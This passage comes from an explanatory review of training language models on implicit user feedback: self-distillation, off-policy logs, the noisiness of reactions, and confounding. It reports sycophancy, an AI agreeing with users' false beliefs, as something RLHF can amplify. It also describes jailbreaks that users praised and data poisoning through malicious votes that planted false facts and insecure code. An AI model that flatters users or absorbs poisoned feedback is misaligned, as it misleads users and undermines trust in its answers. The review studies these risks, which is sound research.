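As the comma becomes less probable, the alternatives become more probable, including the marker that ends the answer. After enough such updates, the model should answer "YES" and stop, without needing the complaint. The trainer can compute each update from one logged exchange, without a group of attempts or a separate reward model.

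Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why this might serve users' interests. They assume that a user chooses the next message according to an unstated reward, and that the model reinterprets its answer as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. Under these assumptions, the advantage of a whole answer is, on average, the user's reward for it minus a normalising term. They call the assumptions idealised, and the model does not behave like a Bayesian in the YES or NO example. A Bayesian who learned that the user had complained would conclude that the assistant had probably given a long answer, since a bare "YES" would not have provoked the complaint. The long answer would then become more probable in hindsight, whereas training needs it to become less probable. The method works here because the prompt tells the model to treat the complaint as guidance, so the experiments support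 the method better than the derivation does.

### When the next message is about something else

Many follow-up messages contain no feedback. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Of the messages after the first in each conversation, about 55% were new requests, 36% were new attempts that included feedback, and fewer than 2% expressed praise or satisfaction.

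In the examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, new requests didn't cause large updates. If they did, most of what the model learned would be noise. When the assistant drafted an email and the user then asked "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout the email, because the question had no bearing on the email's wording. But when a user asked for a formal rewrite of an email, informal words such as "Hey" and "Just" got large negative advantages.

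These examples were illustrative, so they don't show how often the method ignores irrelevant messages. Some unrelated messages also produced weakly positive advantages, as if a change of subject were mild approval. Users often change the subject, so even small advantages might add up over a large log.

### Results on real conversations

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, which keeps about 3% of WildChat by selecting conversations with signs of feedback. They trained four models on 14,000 of these conversations, which contain about 50,000 interactions. They then repeated the Qwen3-8B training with 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat.

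| Model and logs | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, curated | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, curated | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT, curated | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
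| Olmo3-7B-DPO, curated | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, uncurated | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Qwen3-4B gained most on AlpacaEval but got worse at mathematics and coding. Qwen3-8B improved on every measure with curated logs. With uncurated logs it gained less, and its mathematics and coding score fell slightly. Many of the other changes are tiny. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a rise from 80.2 to 80.4 is about one more correct answer. The safest conclusion is that training on noisy real conversations did no serious damage and sometimes helped, especially in producing the kind of answer that AlpacaEval's judge scores highly.

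Another group got worse results with the same method. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* applied it to 15,000 interactions from WildFB, another dataset derived from WildChat, and all four scores fell for both models tested. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score dropped from 44.5 to 41.8 and its IFEval score from 82.6 to 79.8. The data may partly explain this, since a judge model rated the feedback as fully usable in only about half of the WildFB tasks. But Kleine Buening and colleagues got small gains even from random conversations, so noisy data can't be the whole explanation. The second group also trained a LoRA adapter and was comparing the method with its own.

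Its own method first splits the user's next message into separate points. It uses self-distillation only for points that any valid answer must satisfy, such as a factual correction, and adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. On the same logs, this part of the method alone raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score to 47.0. The result seems to depend heavily on how much of the user's message the model is given when it re-evaluates its answer.

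### Personalisation with simulated users

Self-distillation has given more consistent results in teaching a model one user's preferences, though only with simulated users. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a model to simulate a user who wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95% after 200. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences, the trained model soon adapted to them.

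In a longer test, Qwen3-8B trained over 1,500 simulated interactions, with a new preference introduced every 500. The three preferences were compatible, and the model kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and judged the results.

The simulated user was instructed to comment briefly and only on its assigned preferences, but real feedback is rarely so focused. The judge was instructed to ignore factual correctness, so these tests could not detect whether a model became less accurate while adopting the right style.

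Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, found similar gains with other simulated users. Three models trained by self-distillation beat their original versions in 84.5% to 89% of comparisons. But they point out that training on raw conversations leaves it unclear which preferences the model has learned. They instead have the model write down hypotheses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revise them as it sees more conversations. These hypotheses are in the model's context both during training and when it answers. A version that also kept summaries of the conversations beat ordinary self-distillation in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.5 percentage points.

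*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines written feedback with scores. After each reply from the user, a judge model scores the previous answer as good, bad or neither. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also condenses it into a hint for self-distillation. In a test, a model shared by three simulated users took an average of 14.1 sessions to learn their preferences from scores alone, 29.7 from hints alone and 10.3 from both. Hints contain more information than scores, but many replies don't yield a hint.

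When each user had a separate model, the combined method took 15.0 sessions, compared with 15.1 for two systems that stored memories without changing the weights. The preferences were very simple. One user objected to any grading comment shorter than 100 tokens, so the model could satisfy this user by writing more, whether or not the extra text was useful.

### What the model cannot see

In self-distillation, the model learns to match predictions made with information it won't have later. Suppose users in Lisbon and Chicago make identical requests for an invitation on 3 April. The Lisbon user's reply makes 03/04 more probable in hindsight, and the Chicago user's reply makes 04/03 more probable. At the next request, the model has neither reply. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under one common version of the training objective,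 the model can do no better than match the average of these hindsight predictions. In the example, it would split its probability between the two formats. More training can't remove this error, because the request doesn't indicate which format the user wants.

The model might also fill the gap with a guess. If most of the Lisbon users in the log happened to mention a football match, it could learn to put the day first whenever a request mentions football. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes a related problem in which performance peaks early, then declines as the model learns associations between questions and the particular hidden information it was trained with. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews self-distillation for mathematics and identifies the main failure as collapse, a gradual narrowing of the ways the model can reason. These failures may be milder in training on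 conversations, because the hidden information in mathematics is often a full solution, which reveals far more than a typical chat message.

### Logs from an older model

The policy gradient formula requires on-policy data, and a log from an older version contains the wrong mix of actions. Suppose the old version answered formally 80% of the time and casually 20%, while the current version does the reverse. An update from the old log would be based mainly on reactions to formal answers, which the current version seldom gives, and on little evidence about the casual answers that users now mostly see.

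The standard correction, called importance sampling, multiplies each logged example by

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

where $\mu$ is the version that produced the log. Formal answers get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and casual ones get 0.8/0.2 = 4. This removes the bias on average, as *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) sets out. But the few casual answers in the log now have a large influence, so a handful of unusual reactions can distort the update.

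The problem is worse for long answers because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each of 200 tokens has become 5% more probable, the weight is about 17,000. Large weights make the update noisy, but limiting them brings back some of the bias, a trade-off that *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses.

Importance sampling also requires the old model's token probabilities. WildChat doesn't include these for the GPT models that wrote its answers, so Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on the logged answers without a correction. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* gives a bound on the resulting error for its own version of self-distillation:

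$$\lVert g_{\text{log}}-g_{\text{on}}\rVert\le 2G\,D_{\text{TV}}$$

Here $g_{\text{log}}$ is the update from the log and $g_{\text{on}}$ is the update from the current model's own answers. $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradient at any point in an answer. $D_{\text{TV}}$ measures how much the partial answers in the log differ from those the current model would write, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The bound is reassuring when the log comes from a version of the model that is a few updates old. When the log comes from a different company's model, $D_{\text{TV}}$ may be close to 1, and the bound then doesn't rule out an update in entirely the wrong direction.

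Replacing the old answers creates another mismatch. Jin and colleagues didn't want to train Llama on GPT's output, so they had Llama write new answers for the assistant's side of the WildChat conversations. They kept the users' messages, even though those users had been reacting to ChatGPT. A complaint about a missing example might therefore follow a new answer that already has one.

Cursor avoids these problems by collecting fresh reactions to each new version of Tab, but users have to live with any faults the latest update introduced until the next version is ready. Using fresh data also takes more computing time, because training has to wait for new answers. *COPC* (2026) tested a method that keeps training on answers from versions up to 64 steps old while correcting for their age. The method ran 1.7 times as fast as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, when PPO waited for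 fresh answers at every step. That comparison doesn't include the time people take to react, which is probably the slowest part of learning from users.

### Extracting lessons before training

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), before any weight update, a model reads logged attempts one at a time and adds general lessons to those it has already written down. The model then responds, without the lessons, to situations taken from other logged attempts. A frozen copy of the model, with the lessons in its context, calculates the probability it would have given each token of the response. Training moves the model's predictions towards the copy's, so that it no longer needs the lessons in its context. The improved model goes back into use and produces the next log.

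This keeps the responses on-policy even though the situations come from a log. The trainer also doesn't need access to the user's environment, because the model writes only one response at a time and the frozen copy evaluates it.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on two text games whose rules they had removed from the instructions. In one of them, Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 7.5% of puzzles without experience. With raw logs of past games in its context it solved 10.9%, but after training on those logs it solved 7.8%. With extracted lessons in its context it solved 18.2%, and after training on them it solved 21.4%.

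Lessons also worked better when they came from the model's own games. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes, Qwen3-1.7B scored 7.3% before training. It scored 22.7% after training on lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B, and 31.1% after training on its own lessons. The larger model's lessons may have described strategies that the smaller one couldn't carry out. When Dong and colleagues instead trained the small model on responses written by the copy with the lessons, it did worse at the game and lost some of its ability to follow other instructions.

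The lessons are readable, so an operator could delete a bad one before it reached the weights. The published procedure doesn't include this check, so the model could write down a false lesson. In a game, it would soon get evidence against that lesson, because the environment shows exactly what happened after every move and the rules are the same for every player. Chat logs offer much weaker protection, because a lesson about how to write dates can be right for a user in Lisbon and wrong for one in Chicago.

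## How much does a user's reaction say about the quality of an answer?

A developer working from a chat log can judge a user's reaction only by what the user did next, and users who are pleased, polite, misled or in a hurry can all leave the same record.

### Types of implicit feedback

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts implicit feedback into five types that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend defined in 2024. Each type can mean more than one thing, as the Lisbon conversation illustrates.

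| Type | Example | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Write the invitation with the day first" | The user has thought of a new requirement |
| Complaint with a correction | "In Portugal the day goes first" | The correction is right only for some users |
| Complaint without a correction | "That date is wrong" | The user is mistaken |
| Request for clarification | "Which month is that?" | The user wants extra detail, and the answer was fine |
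| Praise | "Perfect, thanks" | The user is being polite or missed an error |

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users were mainly comparing models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users were mostly doing everyday tasks. Two of the researchers labelled about half of the conversations independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

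$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two people agree on 85% of messages when 50% is expected by chance, kappa is 0.70. The researchers reached 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 on its exact type. This is fairly good agreement about what users meant, but it doesn't show that the users were right.

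Millions of conversations are too many to label by hand, so developers use language models to find the feedback in them. GPT-4o-mini did this poorly. It correctly judged whether a message contained feedback 41.6% of the time, and identified the exact type 49.0% of the time. The first task should be easier, so these accuracy figures look unreliable. Still, the model found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged had none.

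### How often do users react?

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the language model gpt-oss-120b to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers read a sample of 200 and found that most of the neutral messages were unrelated new requests.

Other counts are much higher, including the 36% that Jin and colleagues classified as new attempts with feedback. Liu and colleagues found feedback in more than half of the messages late in long conversations, but one of their results tables implies an overall rate of about two thirds and another implies about a quarter. Different definitions of feedback probably explain much of the gap between these counts and the lower ones. Peng and colleagues told the model to count a message as feedback only if the evidence was strong and explicit, whereas Liu and colleagues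 also counted requests such as one to label the y-axis of a plot.

A user's follow-up request might be a complaint about the answer or a new wish. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to classify whether feedback from real conversations would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% of cases as applying to everyone, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications in a sample. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. An assistant could usefully remember this for that user, but it doesn't mean the first recipe was bad.

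### Silence

A user who leaves without comment may have found the answer or given up. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it found them in 62,557. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. Sometimes the user left, and sometimes the user accepted a wrong answer that the assistant had given confidently.

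If we assume that nobody complained about a good answer, 86,811 conversations had no complaint, and 37,443 of these were successes and 49,368 were failures. By this rough estimate, learning that a user didn't complain would lower the chance of failure only from 63% to 57%.

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had little opportunity to complain. In longer conversations, users did not overtly complain about half of the failures. A model labeled the failures using a summary of signals in each conversation, and nobody asked the users whether they were satisfied.

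The assistants in these logs were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible, but no user had seen the new answers, so we can't tell how people would have reacted to them. If answers fail less often, a user's silence will more often follow a good answer, even if users are no better at noticing mistakes.

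### Can users tell when an answer is wrong?

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Pushback depended less on whether the assistant's position was correct, as rated by a model, than on whether it agreed with the user.

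| Share of replies that pushed back (%) | Assistant correct | Assistant incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, after a challenge | 19.3 | 23.8 |
| Real users, after an endorsement | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| Simulated users, after a challenge | 21.1 | 48.8 |
| Simulated users, after an endorsement | 16.2 | 58.1 |

Suppose a developer estimates that one in five challenges is mistaken. By these figures, an objection from the user should raise that estimate to only about 24%, or to about 33% if the correctness labels come from a different model. The two models often disagreed about what was correct ($\kappa=0.52$), and Huang hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

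The simulated users in the table, played by a GPT-6 model, objected mainly when the assistant was wrong. An experiment that trains on their reactions would therefore have a cleaner signal than one that trains on real logs. Other simulators behaved differently. Two Claude models were closer to real users in how much a challenge changed their reactions, but they objected much more often overall.

A user's reaction is a less reliable sign of quality when the user has stated an opinion, because it may reflect whether the answer agrees with them. Users have better evidence of an answer's quality when it contains code they can run. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development.

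Approval can also depend on how an assistant treats people. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model different instructions and had about 400 people use it to discuss policy or get feedback on emails. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement was 81.9% accurate in a separate test where a simulated user kept challenging its answers. The model without special instructions scored 59.6%, and a version told to agree and validate scored 8.7%. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

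The accuracy figures came from other questions and the policy topics had no agreed answer, so the participants were not necessarily rewarding errors. The two versions designed to flatter scored no higher than the ordinary model.

People notice some unreliability, but they may not know which answers deserve a thumbs down. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had talked to a consistently unhelpful assistant rated how often it was wrong at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for a helpful one. But they couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or deliberately misleading them. On the final question, 51% answered correctly before the conversation and 47% after it.

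*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude conversations that could undermine users' own beliefs or judgement received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and there is no record of how the same users would have rated a different answer.

The meaning of a rating can also change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters could prefer one answer, call a tie or reject both. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rejecting both rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often as before. A developer who pools two years of thumbs ratings, in which users judge each answer on its own, could therefore mistake rising expectations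 for a difference between answers.

### Jailbreaks and refusals

Users sometimes understand what an answer gives them but approve of it for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random requests in both of their datasets, LMSYS and WildChat. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers were responses to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Users thanked the model for complying and encouraged it to continue. But in WildChat, requests followed by praise also had the highest average quality, perhaps because clear, demanding requests received good answers.

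A good answer can also get a bad reaction, as when a model correctly refuses a harmful request and the user complains. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints in a dataset of about 186,000 examples. A reward model trained with the corrections preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, compared with only 28.5% for one trained without them. The model trained without them was more accurate on harmless requests that deserved an answer (97.0% compared with 72.0%), so it had learned to favour answering almost regardless of the request. A few hundred wrong labels probably had this much effect because the dataset contained little other evidence about refusals.

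### Star ratings and search queries

The difference between explicit ratings and implicit signals appeared before chat assistants. eBay translated product titles from English to Spanish and let shoppers rate the translations from one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, analysed 148,000 of these ratings. They had three bilingual annotators rate 1,000 of the same titles, and the annotators' average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' ($\rho=-0.05$). The annotators also barely agreed with one another ($\kappa=0.12$). Shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or their purchase rather than the translation.

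Training directly on the star ratings didn't help the translation model. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 28.38 before this training and 28.19 afterward, whether the ratings were real or randomly assigned.

A search query gave more specific information because it showed which word the shopper would have used. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a product whose translated title used "cerradura" for lock. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded individual words that matched queries, and their measure of the match between titles and queries rose from 46.0% to 68.1%.

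But most of this improvement didn't depend on feedback. Training on the logged translations without using the queries as a reward raised the match to 63.2% and BLEU to 34.39. Adding the reward raised BLEU only to 34.52. The original model had never seen product titles, so it learned mainly from examples of them. Experiments on chat logs could have the same problem. A model may improve because it sees realistic requests or better answers, while the users' reactions add little.

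### Training on complaints

Liu and colleagues made such a comparison. They took answers that users had complained about and used GPT-4o-mini to replace them, either by revising the old answer using the complaint or by writing a new answer from the original request alone. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 of these replacements. As baselines, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests and used KTO, a method that makes praised answers more probable and criticised answers less probable.

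MTBench contains 80 short, two-part exercises written by people. WildBench contains longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers on both.

| Logs and training method | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, KTO | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS, new answers, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
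| LMSYS, new answers, criticised requests | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, revised using complaints | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat, new answers, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, new answers, criticised requests | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, revised using complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on revisions based on complaints gave the best MTBench score in three of the four combinations of logs and model. On WildBench, it gave lower scores than training on new answers to random requests in all four. Mistral still improved greatly on WildBench, but would have improved more by learning from GPT-4o-mini without the complaints.

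Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests. A model trained to anticipate complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes, and may therefore follow explicit instructions less closely. For instance, a model trained on the vegan pasta request would learn to give a vegan recipe to someone who had asked only for pasta.

The logs mostly contain answers from Vicuna-13B and the 2023 GPT models, so users may have been complaining about faults that current models no longer have. Separate studies by Huang and by Peng and colleagues used a larger version of WildChat, with conversations up to July 2025, but neither repeated this training experiment.

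### Useful feedback that judges miss

Don-Yehiya and colleagues disputed the conclusion that feedback adds little. They inserted known errors, such as swapped cause and effect, into good answers to difficult requests. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of these errors when asked to improve the answer, and 95.6% when it also had feedback explaining the solution. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. In a smaller test, even feedback that only said the answer was wrong raised the success rate by 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

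On feedback from real conversations, success rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are harder to interpret because success meant addressing what the user had said, which gave an obvious advantage to a model that could read the user's message. The automatic verdicts on these conversations also agreed poorly with a human check ($\kappa=0.24$).

The researchers then had a judge model compare the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge should have chosen that revision every time, but on the real conversations it did so in only 34% of cases for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. It often favoured stylistic changes over substantive corrections, and it did especially poorly on errors that a model of similar ability couldn't fix without help.

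This could explain part of the earlier result, since Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic judges. Their reward model scored the revisions based on complaints above entirely new answers in only 48% of LMSYS cases, even with the complaint in its input, and in 19% without it. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revisions and changed no weights, so they haven't shown that training on this feedback would have improved the WildBench results.

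### A reward model trained on real conversations

Peng and colleagues offer stronger evidence that training can extract something useful. They graded users' reactions from 1 for explicit rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, and left out most neutral messages. For a request and answer $x$, their reward model estimates the probability that the user's grade $y$ exceeds each level, and adds these up:

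$$R(x)=1+P(y>1\mid x)+P(y>2\mid x)+P(y>3\mid x)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. The eight-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on a difficult test of choosing the correct answer despite distracting differences in style, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, this version scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight conventional models.

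The researchers used the scores to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, with gains in mathematics and instruction following. With a conventional reward model, the average reached 60.4. Training only on answers written in advance gave an average of 58.6, so most of the benefit depended on scoring fresh answers.

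It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from users. When a user's message was ambiguous, the labelling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to grade the answer as good or bad using its own judgment, so the reward model learned partly from another model's grades. However, Peng and colleagues found that reactions from ten times as many users produced a better reward model when the number of examples was held constant. Users' individual biases may have averaged out, but more users also meant more varied requests.

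### Votes meant to mislead

Some users may react dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user with no special access could plant content in a model through ordinary prompts and up or down votes, if the developer later trained on those votes. Two models with about seven billion parameters became more likely to endorse invented facts and false financial news, and to write insecure code. Their general test scores barely changed, so a routine evaluation might not have revealed the problem.

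The effect of the malicious votes depended mainly on their number and much less on their share of the log, so having many honest users may offer less protection than developers assume.

The models were much less likely to give the planted facts when they answered freely than when they chose between two statements. For invented facts and false news, the models usually went back to their earlier answers. Even when half of a set of 10,000 examples was malicious, planted content appeared in only 16% of free answers. Insecure code persisted more, appearing in 60% of free answers after much less malicious feedback. Hillel and colleagues didn't test commercial systems, which may have safeguards against such votes.

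## Why can an ambiguous signal teach the wrong lesson?

User feedback can teach a model the wrong lesson when users' mistakes correlate with some feature of the answers, such as length or tone, because the model can then raise its measured reward by producing more of that feature. Mistakes unrelated to any such feature, as when one user thanks the assistant for a wrong answer and another forgets to thank it for a right one, partly cancel out over a large log.

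### Random errors

Suppose that an accurate reward $r^*$ would be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and that the recorded reward $r$ has a probability $e$ of being the wrong way round. On average, the recorded reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=e+(1-2e)\,r^*$$

The policy gradient multiplies each reward by $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which averages to zero over the model's own answers because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. The constant $e$ therefore has no effect on average, which leaves

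$$\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]=(1-2e)\,\mathbb{E}[r^*\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta]$$

The expected update keeps its direction but shrinks, to 60% of its former size at $e=0.2$. Noise falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the developer needs about $1/0.6^2\approx 2.8$ times as much data for the same signal-to-noise ratio, if individual examples vary about as much as before. At $e=0.5$ the reactions contain no information, and beyond that point training makes the model worse.

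Wrong approval and wrong disapproval usually have different rates. If bad answers get a good reaction with probability $\rho^+$ and good answers get a bad one with probability $\rho^-$, the factor $1-2e$ becomes

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. In the paper's mathematical model of GRPO, noise with a positive $J$ slows learning without changing where it ends, but the delay can grow as training goes on. With perfect rewards, the share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time. If the grader sometimes rejects good answers, the share falls in proportion to $1/t$, so cutting it to a quarter means multiplying the training time by four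 instead of two.

Real training runs end before noise becomes harmless. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors by automatic graders. In one study, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, and 75.9% after training with accurate rewards. A different model collapsed when only 30% were flipped.

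Huang's figures on pushback show how weak a signal users' reactions can be. A user's objection has a $J$ of only 0.045 as a test of whether the assistant was mistaken to challenge that user. If one challenge in five is mistaken, a developer would need roughly 500 times as much data as with perfect labels, and even that estimate assumes that the errors are random.

### An invented example

Suppose an assistant receives 500 easy requests and 500 hard ones. Users say thank you after 40% of answers to easy requests and 10% of answers to hard ones, regardless of the answer's style. The current model ends 80% of its answers to easy requests and 20% of its answers to hard ones with a short summary.

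| | Answers | Thanks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with summary | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Easy, without summary | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Hard, with summary | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Hard, without summary | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All with summary | 500 | 170 | 34% |
| All without summary | 500 | 80 | 16% |

Users thanked the assistant more than twice as often when its answer included a summary, and 68% of the thanked answers had one. Yet the summaries had no effect. Difficulty is a confounder because it influences both the answer's style and the user's reaction.

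A reward model that can't tell easy requests from hard ones would learn to predict a 34% chance of thanks for an answer with a summary and a 16% chance for one without. If the assistant then wrote several answers to a hard request, the reward model would score those with summaries higher, and reinforcement learning would make summaries more common.

Real reward models can use the request to estimate difficulty, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose the reward model classifies difficulty correctly 80% of the time. Among requests it classifies as easy, thanks would still follow 38% of answers with summaries and 25% of those without. Among requests it classifies as hard, the rates would be 25% and 12%. The gap is about 13 percentage points in both groups, compared with 18 when the model has no information about difficulty.

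Supervised fine-tuning on the thanked answers can teach the same habit more directly. Summaries appear in 80% of the thanked answers to easy requests and 20% of those to hard ones, the same rates as before, so a model that recognised difficulty perfectly would learn nothing new. If the model didn't recognise difficulty, it would learn to add summaries 68% of the time, more than tripling their frequency on hard requests.

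### How fresh answers act as an experiment

A medical trial assigns treatments at random so that healthier patients don't all end up in one group. Sampling from the current policy is similar. For a given request, chance decides whether the answer includes a summary, regardless of the user's mood or how hard they find the topic.

The policy gradient makes use of this randomness. Consider the log-odds of adding a summary, which increase as summaries become more probable. When the current model adds a summary with probability $p$, a rewarded answer with a summary pushes the log-odds up by $1-p$, and a rewarded answer without one pushes them down by $p$. Out of 100 easy requests, 80 answers have summaries and 32 of them earn thanks, for a total push of $32\times0.2=6.4$ upwards. The other 20 answers earn 8 thanks, for a push of $8\times0.8=6.4$ downwards. On 100 hard requests, the two pushes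 are both 1.6. Summaries receive most of the thanks, but the rarer answers without them count for more, and the pushes cancel out. In general, the expected push on requests of one kind is

$$p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the rewards for answers with and without summaries to those requests.

This cancellation depends on the logged answers being sampled with the current model's probabilities. Suppose a newer model adds summaries to half of all its answers, but the developer trains it on the old log. Each thanked answer then pushes toward or away from summaries by 0.5. Over 100 easy and 100 hard requests, thanked answers with summaries push toward them by a total of 17, and thanked answers without summaries push away by 8, so the confounding returns. Importance sampling would remove it on average.

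Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a similar rule for training against a reward model with a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer has some feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the training. When $\beta$ is small, the feature's frequency changes by about

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big(g(x,y),\,r(x,y)\big)$$

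The covariance measures whether the feature and the reward vary together among the model's own answers to the same prompt. In the invented example, when the reward is users' actual thanks, the covariance is zero for both easy and hard requests, but 0.045 when the two groups are mixed. If the reward comes from a reward model that has already learned to reward summaries, the covariance is positive for both groups, and generating fresh answers doesn't help. The developer also has to collect fresh reactions to get the benefit of the experiment.

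### A reward that measures the wrong thing

An experiment can correctly show that a feature earns more reward even when it is useless. If users say thank you after a summary because it sounds like a polite ending, random sampling will detect that effect and training will produce more summaries. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, can spread this way if users react better to agreement.

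Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers, and every agreeing answer gets 0.5 more reward than every corrective one. In the idealised model of Shapira and colleagues, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours higher reward. Agreement rises to 54% when $\beta=2$ and to 76% when $\beta=4$. A model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time would reach 2.7% when $\beta=2$, so a model that is confident about the facts has some protection.

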